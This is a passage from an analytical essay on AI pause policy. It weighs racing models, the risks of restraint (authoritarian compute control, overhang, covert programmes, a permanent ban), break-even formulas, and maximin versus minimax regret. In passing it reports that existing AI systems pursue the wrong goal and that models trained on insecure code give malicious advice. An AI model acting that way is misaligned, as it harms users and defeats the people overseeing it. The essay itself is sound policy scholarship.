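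Delay in noticing a stop makes things worse, because a firm that stops first falls behind while its unaware rival keeps racing and prolongs the danger. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race until a disaster happens. In a numerical example with a very dangerous technology, this can happen once the average delay exceeds 15 years, if the model's unit of time is a year. The firms tolerate such long delays because each would gain 8.5 times as much from stopping together as from racing forever. In this model, a more dangerous technology makes cooperation easier.

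Distrust is a bigger obstacle. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm may be reckless, meaning it never stops. When trust is low, neither firm ever stops. When trust is high, sensible firms will usually stop, even if they have to go first. At intermediate levels of trust, they may stop together at an agreed time or race to disaster, depending on what each expects the other to do.

Better monitoring can then do harm before it does good. In the same example, suppose each firm gives its rival an 8% chance of being sensible:

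| Average time before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | What sensible firms do |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 years | Stop together at once, or race to disaster |
| Between 7 months and 2.3 years | Always race to disaster |
| Less than 7 months | Find it worthwhile to stop first, though they may still race |

When news of whether a rival has stopped travels slowly, a firm that waits for proof takes on years of extra risk, so it may prefer to stop at the agreed time. Faster news reduces that risk, so each firm waits for the other and neither stops. If news is faster still, a firm can stop first and expect a sensible rival to follow soon enough.

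An 8% chance is very little trust, and it is enough only because the example is so dangerous. It also does not make the world safe, because disaster is certain in this model if either firm is reckless. Even if each firm is 90% likely to be sensible, there is a 19% chance that at least one is reckless and never stops. Agreements between sensible developers therefore leave a large risk unless someone can also restrain the reckless ones.

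Two of the model's assumptions make restraint look easier than it may be. The first is that the danger disappears when development stops, although people would go on using the systems they already had. Fudenberg and Koh show that if this use were dangerous, firms would respond to how fast the risk was growing, not to how high it was. A uniformly higher risk would then prolong the race, because firms would have less left to lose. The second assumption is that firms stop for good, while a real pause can end at any time. The threat to resume could help enforce an early stop, but it could also keep a race going beyond the model's upper limit.

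### Deploying at an expected loss

Tan (2025, revised May 2026) reaches a bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. He models two players competing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people can. The first to deploy takes most or all of the prize, but if the system is misaligned, both suffer equally.

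Let V be the value of the prize, a the chance that the system is aligned, R the cost of ruin to each player, and I the cost of deployment. If the winner takes everything, the two players can expect

leader: aV − (1 − a)R − I

follower: −(1 − a)R

The cost of ruin is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Leading is better than following whenever V is greater than I/a, however high that cost is.

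Suppose that a is 80%, R (the cost of ruin) is 200, I is 10 and V is 50. The leader expects to lose 10 and the follower expects to lose 40, so each player would rather lead, even at a loss. The leader expects to profit only if V is above 62.5, but leading beats following whenever V is above 12.5. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 62.5 the "suicide region". If R doubles to 400, the region grows, because its upper limit rises to 112.5 while its lower limit stays at 12.5. Even with R at 200, a planner who counted both players' losses would deploy only if V were above 112.5.

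This result depends on treating the rival's deployment as inevitable. If neither player deploys, both get zero in the example, which is better than losing 10, so a player who is confident that the other will wait should wait too. In a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, players choose whether to cooperate before the race begins. Tan acknowledges that cooperation can be stable in that model if the expected harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first, but replies that his own model describes a race already under way. The Davos remarks fit either account, since both executives said they would prefer a joint pause and Amodei doubted that anyone could enforce one.

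So these models differ mainly in what a player expects its rival to do after the player stops. In *Racing to Ruin*, the rival can see the stop and follow, and greater danger gives it a stronger reason to do so. In Tan's model, the rival deploys anyway, even when the danger is greater.

Tan also makes the objection to Anthropic's bet precise. Suppose a player thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being aligned and its rival's only 75%. With R at 200, preventing the rival from deploying is worth 10 to this player, which covers the whole cost of deployment, so it would rather go first however small the prize. The more it fears a catastrophe, the stronger this motive becomes. Going first does reduce the risk if the player is right about the rival and the rival would deploy. The danger is that both players believe their own system is the safer one, when at most one can be right.

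Tan proposes two remedies. A regulator could make developers deposit money that they forfeit if they deploy without a safety certificate, or a treaty could guarantee the loser part of the prize. In the example, the players would act as the planner would if the deposit were 400, twice each player's loss from ruin, or if the loser's share were about 44%. Tan admits that nobody could post a deposit that large for a global catastrophe. A smaller deposit of 100 would still help by raising the lowest prize that makes leading worthwhile from 12.5 to 37.5.

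He also argues that a "warning shot", a serious but limited AI disaster, would not slow the race unless it led to measures like these, because it would only make ruin look worse. But a disaster would probably also make developers less confident that their systems were aligned, which could have some effect even without new laws. In his model, if a fell from 80% to 40%, leading would become worthwhile only at a V above 25.

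### How much lead there is to lose

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. A six-month pause by American developers alone would use up most of that average lead. The 1.3-year pause that is often optimal in Bostrom's model would leave Chinese developers about nine months ahead if they kept up their pace. They might slow down without American models to learn from, but a pause could also drive development into secret or military programmes, where neither side could easily check whether the other had stopped.

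Losing the lead does more harm if alignment is easy, because the winner then gets a powerful system that does what it is told, and it matters a great deal who gives the orders. If alignment is hard, the winner may not control the system at all, and who wins matters mainly because some developers are more careful than others. In Tan's model, likewise, the lowest prize that makes leading worthwhile rises from 12.5 to 50 if the chance of alignment falls from 80% to 20%. Ceding ground therefore does harm mainly when the alarm about alignment was false, and people who say their side must stay ahead are assuming that alignment is fairly easy, even if they don't say so.

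## How excessive caution could itself cause a catastrophe

The false alarms described so far lead to deaths or the loss of money, credibility or an advantage over rivals, but humanity would survive them. Some critics think restraint could permanently ruin humanity's future. If they are right, false alarms can be irreversible too, and the argument for caution can no longer rest on the claim that only misses are.

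Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or the campaign for one, could backfire. Several would mainly waste effort. For example, regulators might demand paperwork that does nothing about the real dangers, or AI companies might become defensive and push safety researchers aside. The gravest possibilities are that a system of control outlasts its purpose, capabilities jump suddenly when the pause ends, development shifts to worse actors, the world stays exposed to other dangers for longer, or a ban becomes permanent.

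Supporters of a pause object that much of this list describes pauses that failed, which doesn't count against a pause that works. But campaigners can't be sure of getting a pause that works. The campaign group PauseAI accepts this, and its *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* warns that a political compromise, such as a badly enforced treaty, might be worse than no pause.

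### Enforcement that hardens into authoritarian rule

The enforcers of a worldwide halt to AI development would have to find out who owns powerful AI chips and what the owners do with them, and be able to stop anyone who breaks the rules. These powers would give them control of a resource on which much of the economy depends. A government could use that control against its opponents and stay in office permanently.

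*Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* argues against strict control of the world's computing power. Its author, who advised the US government on export controls for AI chips, thinks such control would probably create more risk than it removed, especially while democracy is in retreat. The result could even be worse than extinction if it combined lasting oppression with vast suffering.

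A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that doubts developers will solve alignment in time, illustrates what strict control could involve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need its approval and monitoring. Anyone with computing power equivalent to more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware at a monitored site. The coalition would also ban some research on algorithms, and check compliance through interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblowers.

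Campaigners often compare such rules with controls on nuclear material, since governments track uranium and inspect reactors without this having led to a world dictatorship. The *Draconian measures* essay rejects the comparison because uranium in bulk has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can watch the power stations without monitoring the people who use the power. AI chips have many legitimate uses, and inspectors would have to examine what users are doing to tell whether a chip is training a forbidden model. The author spent months looking for a technical method that would detect only the dangerous uses, and concluded that there probably isn't one. The essay still accepts some export controls and rules that make sellers identify their customers.

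Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the powers in their draft. But they think the present course is far more dangerous, because a private company will probably build superintelligence if nobody stops it, and between one and ten people might then control the most powerful technology in history. Scher and colleagues would limit the coalition's powers through narrow legal authority, transparency and joint control by several countries.

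Their reply, like the worry about losing the lead to a rival, is strongest if alignment is easy. If alignment is hard, the choice is between accepting the enforcers' power and risking that nobody is in control.

The amount of surveillance needed also depends on whether the research ban works. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. To give the same protection, the limit on unmonitored chips would have to shrink at the same rate, from 16 to one in about two and a half years. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor people's home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider wrong. They would therefore restrict research, and they say this would affect the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills. The nuclear comparison is therefore reasonable for a short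 halt with present algorithms, but it gets weaker each year research continues.

### A jump when the pause ends

An overhang is unused computing power or methods that build up during a pause and allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends. In a passage that PauseAI reproduces, the AI researcher Nora Belrose writes that the computing power a given sum buys doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. If that trend continued during a pause, AI systems would run at least 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty. Developers could use all of that improvement as soon as governments lifted the pause.

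A jump in capability is dangerous because people mostly learn to control a technology by correcting its faults as it improves. If each AI system is only slightly stronger than the last, developers can see what goes wrong and use older systems they trust to check the new one. After a jump, the older systems would be far too weak to check the new one, and whoever jumped first might gain enormous power over everyone else. Bostrom adds that society would have had no practice living with intermediate systems. In his extreme case, the pause lasts until people can run dangerous models on home computers, and nobody can govern the models after that.

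Better algorithms could matter more than better chips. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, the same computing power could do 243 times as much training after five years. Chips with the same performance would by then cost a quarter as much, so a fixed budget would buy about 970 times as much effective training. The real figure should be lower, because researchers would make slower progress if they could not test their ideas in large training runs.

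PauseAI's answer is to pause the relevant improvements in chips too. It also supports limits on algorithms, but concedes that these are harder to enforce because software is harder to trace than hardware. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, sees the same difficulty. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), he explains that every chip that escapes control becomes more dangerous as algorithms improve.

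PauseAI also wants the pause to continue until developers know how to build AI safely, including on newer hardware. That condition deals with the overhang if governments choose to end the pause, but not if the agreement collapses.

Governments could release the better chips gradually, but this would help less than one might expect. Suppose they spread ten years of improvements over the following ten years, while chips kept improving at the usual rate. Available computing power per dollar would then grow 256-fold in that decade, doubling every 15 months instead of every 30. Progress would still be much faster than if there had never been a pause.

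### Development in secret, military or less careful hands

A pause can also change who builds advanced AI. Bostrom warns that if a government exempts national security from its ban, work could move from companies to the military, with more attention to destructive uses, less democratic oversight and perhaps less competent alignment work. An international ban could lead some signatories to run covert programmes, or start a conflict when one country accuses another of cheating. The least cautious researchers in a pausing country might also work remotely for laboratories abroad.

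The risk from stopping depends on whether rivals stop too. In an example from Carlsmith's essay, two countries are racing to build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50% if the first country builds it, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the first country stops alone, the risk rises by 10 percentage points, but if its rival stops too, the risk falls by 40 points. On these figures, stopping reduces the expected risk if the rival has more than a 20% chance of following.

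That chance is hard to judge at the moment. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported in September 2026 that the heads of several American AI companies had begun calling for a slowdown, and that China had called the idea a "Cold War tactic".

In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) thinks that safety-minded companies should not stop alone while others keep racing. He prefers a global pause, but if nobody can arrange one, he wants these companies to stay ahead for as long as possible. They would then pause together just before reaching superintelligence and use their lead, which they would not have if they had dropped out earlier, to do alignment research with the most advanced systems available.

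In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving objects that a company can pause training without dropping out of the race. Irving defends a limited or conditional pause, in which the company moves its staff to alignment and product work and resumes training if its pause does not lead others to pause. This limits how much ground the company can lose. But it would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether others were following, and Irving notes that companies rarely act on such evidence.

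Advocates of a global pause rely on the fact that frontier AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips. PauseAI argues that governments could detect large projects by tracking chip sales, and that the power supply and custom buildings would be hard to hide. It says the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan control the supply chain tightly enough to keep chips from uncooperative states. It also doubts that any non-state group could secretly gather the means to train AGI until at least ten years after the big companies could. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining technical controls, tracing and regulation into a "Compute Pause Button".

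Tracking new sales would not reveal chips that people already own. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger comes from the absolute number of hidden chips, even if they are a shrinking share of the world's total. The coalition they propose would search for existing chips using supply-chain records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. It would not rely on voluntary registration, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

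These methods would probably catch most large commercial projects. They are less reliable against a state that hides chips it already has, and control of the supply chain lasts only until other countries can make comparable chips. Any treaty that depends on threats to stop forbidden projects also carries some risk of war. PauseAI says military intervention might be necessary in extreme cases, and the draft treaty allows members to go beyond sanctions to disrupt a forbidden project.

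### Longer exposure to other dangers

A pause would leave people exposed for longer to the dangers of existing AI systems and to the background hazards in the timing models, such as engineered pandemics, which advanced AI might reduce. The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner argue more generally that faster technological progress can reduce total risk even when new technology is dangerous.

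In the simplest model in *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is. The total risk, X, is the yearly risk at each level of technology times the number of years spent at that level, summed over all levels. The chance of long-term survival is e^(−X).

Suppose humanity has to pass through a dangerous stage in which the risk of catastrophe is 0.2% a year. If this takes 50 years, the total risk is about 9.5%. At double the speed it takes 25 years, and the total risk is about 4.9%. People may feel less safe during the faster transition because new dangers arrive sooner, but they are exposed to each one for less time.

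This argument works only if technology eventually makes the world very safe. If the yearly risk never falls far enough, catastrophe is certain in the long run at any speed, so faster progress cannot make survival less likely. A permanent standstill also makes catastrophe certain, because people would face the same yearly risk forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to 1924. The yearly risk may have been lower then, but humanity would have to live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again.

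Their second model gives a reason to expect the risk to fall. As in Jones's models, people care more about safety as they get richer, so a government that weighs consumption against safety will spend more on safety. The yearly risk first rises with new technology and then falls as this spending grows. In this model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is above 1. Faster growth then helps by shortening the dangerous period and by making people rich enough to pay for safety sooner.

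The effect is modest in their illustration, which sets γ at 1.5 and today's risk at 0.1% a year. Under these assumptions, humanity has about a 65% chance of long-term survival, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises it by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year standstill in all technology would lower it by about 0.6 points. Reducing extinction risk from AI by one percentage point during the standstill would make up for that loss.

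The argument does not apply directly to an AI pause, because the models assume that all technologies speed up or slow down together. When only some technologies speed up, the result can reverse. In one of the paper's examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, and humanity may survive if dangerous technology advances slowly enough. If dangerous technology speeds up past a certain point while safety measures do not, catastrophe becomes certain. A pause limited to the most dangerous AI systems would instead hold back one source of danger while vaccines and other protections continue to improve.

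The result can also fail when the danger comes from developing a technology rather than having it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use ζ to measure how steeply the yearly risk rises with the speed of development. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly risk but halves the time, so the total risk stays the same. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly risk, so the total risk doubles. Superintelligence plausibly belongs in the second case, because alignment researchers need time to find faults however fast capabilities improve. In some versions of the model, good policy can make faster progress safer even when ζ is above 1.

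Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume good policy. They accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could make faster progress more dangerous, and they say their work is no argument against regulating risky technologies. They recommend well-targeted safety measures that do little to slow technological progress in general. A narrow AI pause could meet that standard, but a general ban on advanced computing would not.

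Even where the argument holds, advanced AI reduces other dangers only if it does what people intend. A pause therefore leaves people exposed to those dangers for longer mainly if alignment is easy, or becomes easy during the pause.

### Never building beneficial AI

If restraint never ended, people would permanently lose whatever only advanced AI could provide. On the person-affecting view, everyone now alive would miss the chance of a much longer life. On the impersonal view, humanity might survive but achieve only a small part of what it could have, which many philosophers would count as an existential catastrophe.

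In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026), a pseudonymous blogger on the forum LessWrong, thinks this would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. wolajacy attributes the recent speed of AI progress largely to rapidly growing investment, which depends on momentum and market sentiment. A pause would probably scare investors away, and restarting would be difficult. Progress would then depend on the slow improvement of chips.

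Bostrom, like the writer Matthew Barnett, worries that a temporary pause could become permanent, even if nobody intended it. People often put off something unpleasant when the moment comes, so officials could decide to wait a little longer each time the launch date arrived. Even perfectly consistent officials could delay forever. Those who were healthy and middle-aged might reasonably prefer to wait a few decades, and when that time was up, a new generation of healthy, middle-aged officials would have the same preference. Competition would normally prevent this, but an international body with sole control over the date would have no competitors.

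The AI researcher Katja Grace finds this fear hard to understand. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she compares it to a person on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames because they might never get warm again. If advanced AI is as valuable as its supporters say, future people are unlikely to forget about it. Grace thinks the risk of not restarting for an extremely long time is low, and that the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little.

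Her point is persuasive against the worry that people would lose interest, since investors could return once there was money to make. It is less persuasive against the worry that a regime would stop people who wanted to restart. The danger of a permanent ban therefore depends heavily on the danger of authoritarian enforcement.

Advocates of a pause also propose conditions for ending it. PauseAI would resume development once developers could build provably safe AI. Scher and colleagues suggest softer conditions, such as an alignment field with a record of solving problems over several years and an established consensus on which methods work for superintelligence. Both would allow narrow systems, such as those for self-driving cars, throughout the pause. Carlsmith thinks less general or less independent AI could provide many of the same benefits, though he suspects people would have to give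 up more than its supporters hope. The more such systems can do, the less people would lose under a permanent ban on the dangerous kind.

The fears of a permanent halt and of an overhang also conflict, because a sudden jump requires somebody to spend heavily on AI as soon as the pause ends, while a permanent halt requires that nobody does. Either outcome is possible, but critics who cite both should not treat both as likely.

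### What these risks do to the asymmetry

The break-even formula needs another term if restraint can cause a catastrophe. Let h be the chance that alignment is hard, c the chance of catastrophe if developers then proceed, and e the share of that risk that restraint removes. Let r be the catastrophic risk that restraint itself adds, and d the cost of the delay as a share of everything at stake. (In the earlier formula, p stood for the chance that alignment is hard, and h and r had other meanings.)

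Proceeding has an expected loss of h × c. Restraint leaves a loss of h × c × (1 − e) and adds r and d. Ignoring the small chance that both kinds of catastrophe would have happened, restraint pays when

h × c × e > r + d

Suppose that h is 0.3 and that c and e are both 0.5. The benefit of restraint is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.075. If the delay costs 0.01, restraint pays when r is 0.05, because the total cost is 0.06. It does not pay when r is 0.08, because the total is 0.09. With the other figures unchanged, this is how r affects the break-even probability:

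| Catastrophic risk that restraint adds (r) | Chance that alignment is hard at which restraint breaks even |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 24% |
| 8% | 36% |
| 24% | 100% |

This risk affects the impersonal argument for caution the most. A ten-year delay gives up only about one part in 100 million of the billion-year future discussed earlier, so with r at zero, restraint would be worthwhile even if the chance that alignment is hard were only four in 100 million. If r is just 1%, the break-even point rises to 4%. A larger future makes the delay matter less, but r matters just as much, because a catastrophe from restraint could destroy the same future as a catastrophe from AI. People who care about future generations therefore cannot justify every kind of restraint by pointing to how much is at stake.

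The value of r is hard to estimate, and even its sign is disputed. It should include only the net risk that restraint adds. If Scher and colleagues are right that a treaty would make permanent authoritarian rule less likely, that effect lowers r. If *Draconian measures* is right, the risk of such rule could make r larger than the benefit. Where restraint leads to more dangerous AI, through an overhang or a reckless rival, the added risk can count as a higher r or a lower e, but not both. A permanent ban adds much less to r if nobody could ever have made advanced AI safe.

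The size of r also depends on the kind of pause. Bostrom compares three:

| Kind of pause | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The leading developer uses up its lead | It needs no enforcement and ends when a rival catches up | A lead of a few months may be too short |
| One government imposes a moratorium | It can last longer | Military exemptions, abuse of power, and restrictions that stay too long |
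| Countries agree on a prohibition | It can cover military work and rivals | A permanent ban or global authoritarian control, or secret programmes if enforcement is weak |

He also mentions a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle.

Stricter measures usually remove more of the risk from AI but add more of their own, so the best choice depends on how likely alignment is to be hard. In the next table, c is still 0.5, and the three measures have invented values: light (e = 0.2, r = 0.005, d = 0.002), moderate (e = 0.5, r = 0.03, d = 0.01) and strict (e = 0.8, r = 0.08, d = 0.02). The entries give the net benefit as a percentage of everything at stake.

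| Chance that alignment is hard | Light | Moderate | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.3 | −1.5 | −6.0 |
| 30% | +2.3 | +3.5 | +2.0 |
| 60% | +5.3 | +11.0 | +14.0 |

Someone who thinks alignment is probably easy can support the light measure and consider the strict one a disaster, but those who think it is probably hard will find the light measure far too weak. Carlsmith wants to keep the stricter options open by "building the brakes", so that people can slow AI down if they get stronger evidence that they need to. Having brakes adds less risk than using them, but it still adds some, because a government that can halt AI development already holds much of the power that critics fear.

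## Choosing without probabilities

In the last table, the strict measure was the best choice if alignment had a 60% chance of being hard, and the worst if the chance was 10%. A government that can't say which figure is closer to the truth still has to choose. Decision theorists have proposed rules for such cases that need only a list of possible outcomes and a judgement of how good each is.

### Why alignment may have no usable probability

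In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the odds, from uncertainty, where they cannot. Under Knightian uncertainty, people know the possible outcomes but cannot assign them probabilities. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, illustrates this with an urn of 250 blue and green balls. A player wins $1,000 for drawing a blue ball and pays $1,000 for drawing a green one, but does not know how many there are of each. Sunstein thinks the danger from AI may be like this. He asks whether the chance that AI does horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and sees no basis for an answer.

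*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) gives reasons why the evidence may stay poor. As models get larger, their average error in predicting text falls smoothly, but particular abilities can appear suddenly. Faults can also spread unexpectedly. For instance, models that write insecure code also tend to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. These are good reasons to distrust precise probabilities. Forecasters have had some success predicting capabilities, but nobody has yet been able to check forecasts of whether very capable systems will be aligned.

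Some economists deny that Knightian uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman thought we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event, since we can infer from any choice the odds that would justify it. Sunstein replies that we could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but the dogs may have no idea of the true odds. Similarly, the probability implied by a government's decision to halt AI is not evidence of the real danger.

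One option is to treat every possibility as equally likely, an approach Sunstein calls "essentially arbitrary". The answer depends on how people divide up the possibilities. With two cases, easy and hard, alignment has a 50% chance of being hard. With the ten levels from the first section, and methods that reach level 3, the remaining seven levels are hard, so the chance is 70%.

He also thinks complete ignorance is rare. Regulators can often give a range, such as more than 1% but less than 5%, even if they can't say which values within it are more likely. As with the experts' conflicting estimates, this uncertainty is a problem only when the range includes the break-even probability.

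### Maximin and minimax regret

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 is an excellent outcome and 0 is a catastrophe:

| | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Restrain | 30 | 30 | 30 | 70 |

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Proceeding could yield 0, while restraint always yields 30, so restraint is the maximin choice.

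An option's regret in a given state of the world is the difference between the best outcome available in that state and the outcome the option gives. If alignment is easy, the best available outcome is 100, so restraint has a regret of 70. If alignment is hard, the best available outcome is 30, so proceeding has a regret of 30. The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is proceeding.

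The regret of 70 is F, the cost of a false alarm, and the regret of 30 is M, the cost of a miss. With only two options, minimax regret means choosing the option whose error would do less harm. Someone who thought easy and hard alignment equally likely would make the same choice, so the rule doesn't fully avoid the arbitrary assumption of 50%.

Maximin favours restraint as long as a miss is the worst of the four outcomes. Minimax regret favours restraint only if a miss also does more harm than a false alarm. In Bostrom's go/no-go model, people now alive lose far more years of life from a false alarm than from a miss, so minimax regret favours launching. On the impersonal view, a temporary delay does very little harm compared with extinction, so minimax regret favours restraint.

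Maximin ignores how much people give up. In the table, it would favour restraint even if proceeding were worth a million in an easy world, or if restraint never yielded more than 1. The statistician Leonard Savage, who proposed minimax regret as an alternative, called maximin "ultra-pessimistic" and added that it can make evidence worthless.

In *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, the economist Charles Manski analyses a choice between two drugs. Suppose an existing drug cures half of patients, and nobody knows how well a new one works. Even if the new drug cures 95 of the 100 people in a trial, a doctor who follows maximin will prescribe the old one, because the result could be a fluke and the new drug could be worse. A doctor who follows minimax regret will largely follow the trial result. Likewise, a regulator who followed maximin would not approve an AI system, however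 many tests it passed, unless the tests completely ruled out the danger.

In *Credible Planning under Uncertainty*, Manski also argues that planners can benefit from diversifying. If the options in the table were medical treatments, a hospital could give the "proceed" treatment to 70% of patients and the "restrain" treatment to the rest. The average result would be 79 in the easy case and 9 in the hard one, and the largest regret would fall to 21. Diversifying could work for some ordinary harms from AI, but not for extinction, because governments cannot expose 70% of humanity to it and keep the other 30% safe.

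### When an option nobody chooses changes the choice

Now suppose there is a third option, which is to halt AI development worldwide and spend the money on alignment research. This option yields 0 if alignment is easy, because the benefits come too late, and 80 if alignment is hard.

| | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard | Regret if easy | Regret if hard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
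| Proceed | 100 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Restrain | 30 | 30 | 70 | 50 | 70 |
| Halt | 0 | 80 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

With the halt available, the best possible outcome in the hard world is 80, so the largest regret from proceeding rises from 30 to 80. The largest regret from restraint is still 70. Minimax regret therefore now favours restraint over proceeding, although neither option has changed and nobody is choosing the halt. The choice under maximin stays the same.

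The statistician Herman Chernoff considered this a serious defect in 1954, because an undesirable option should not affect the choice between the others. Manski recalls the economist Ken Binmore calling it "Death to minimax regret" at a conference in 2009. It could also be a practical problem in politics, where campaigners could change a decision by proposing something extreme that they expected everyone to reject.

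Manski replies that a planner has one actual decision to make and wants a good result from it, so consistency across imaginary sets of options has no value in itself. If minimax regret selects a single option, no other option is at least as good in every state and better in some. The economist Amartya Sen has also argued that such consistency is not a sound test by itself, because the context of the decision matters.

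This defence is reasonable if the halt is a real possibility, because people could then do much better in a hard world than they had thought, and proceeding would waste a larger opportunity. But if governments could not enforce the halt, nobody could have achieved the 80, and the option should not be in the table. Anyone using minimax regret therefore has to decide which options are feasible, and people disagree about the feasibility of an AI treaty almost as much as about the probability of catastrophe.

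### Sunstein on worst cases and miracles

Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule a "terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it would probably reduce people's well-being. He describes four situations in which it is attractive:

- The worst case is very bad and not improbable.
- The worst case is highly improbable, but so bad that removing it may still be worthwhile in expected value.
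- The odds have "fat tails", meaning that very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones.
- Regulators cannot assign probabilities.

Maximin is most useful when regulators have no probabilities, because when they have them, an expected-value calculation can already justify removing the worst case.

Even then, Sunstein asks how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives and what people would lose by avoiding it. He builds on the philosopher John Rawls, who thought maximin suits people who cannot rely on probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum it guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the other options. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner used these conditions to defend precautions against climate change, and added that the threat must be realistic.

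The possibility of extinction clearly meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes. The condition about gains is much easier to meet on the impersonal view than on the person-affecting view.

Sunstein thinks real disputes over regulation rarely meet Rawls's condition about gains. He imagines a technology that could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. A country that followed maximin would ban it, even if it could easily bear the loss. He also imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes, each expensive to prevent. If it followed maximin, it could spend everything on the first few and have nothing left for serious harms that were 90% likely.

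The possibility of "miracles" is another reason for caution about the rule. Sunstein uses the word for extraordinarily good outcomes whose probability is low or unknown, and says they may mirror worst cases. If regulators should take a catastrophe seriously without knowing its probability, they have the same reason to take seriously the chance that AI cures most diseases. Sunstein says that removing AI's worst-case scenarios would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He also says that genetically modified crops and nuclear power, which earlier writers thought suited maximin, now look badly dated as examples.

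Yet he ends the 2024 essay by supporting strong protective measures against catastrophes of unknown probability, with AI among his examples, when it would be imprudent to wait and learn. If people take too many precautions, he writes, "well, so be it". That is hard to reconcile with his warnings about lost miracles. A more consistent reading is that he supports strong measures against an AI catastrophe unless they would prevent most of AI's potential benefits.

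### The case for maximin in AI regulation

The law professor Matthew Tokson has fewer reservations. In his Lawfare essay *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), he calls AI a "prime example" of a technology that governments should regulate by maximin. Replying to Narayanan and Kapoor, he points out that governments already act on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities. If they waited for precise figures on AI, he argues, they might act far too late. He cites a survey in which most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more, well above the 3% median in the tournament described earlier.

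Tokson also thinks these estimates have some basis. People can consider how often AI already outperforms humans in narrow fields, how often existing systems pursue the wrong goal, and how often species have died out after meeting more capable ones. They can then multiply the probabilities of the separate steps. This gives them something to reason from, but multiplying the estimates can also multiply their errors. If each of three estimates could be wrong by a factor of three, the product could be wrong by a factor of 27.

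If the experts' 10% estimate is good enough to cite, governments can compare it with a break-even probability and don't need maximin. Otherwise, it isn't good evidence that the danger is substantial.

Maximin is also a poor fit for the policy that Tokson supports. He praised SB 1047, a California bill, later vetoed by the governor, that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. The bill might have made a catastrophe less likely, but the worst possible outcome would have been the same with or without it, so under strict maximin it had no value. Most AI safety proposals have this problem. Tokson's argument works better as a claim that people should accept modest costs to reduce a serious danger even when nobody can measure it, and Sunstein could agree with that.

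### Precautionary and innovation principles

Laws and treaties express similar ideas through the precautionary principle, which has more than 20 definitions. The economist Kim Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, distinguishes three strengths and compares them with a rival principle that some industry groups favour:

| | Precautionary principle | Innovation principle |
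|---|---|---|
| Weak | When serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection. | Governments should fully assess how a proposed rule would affect innovation. |
| Strong | When an activity threatens harm, governments should take precautions, and the activity's supporters bear the burden of proof. | (No separate version) |
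| Super-strong | Governments should prevent a risky activity until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur. | Governments should allow new technology unless someone makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm. They can deal with any problems later. |

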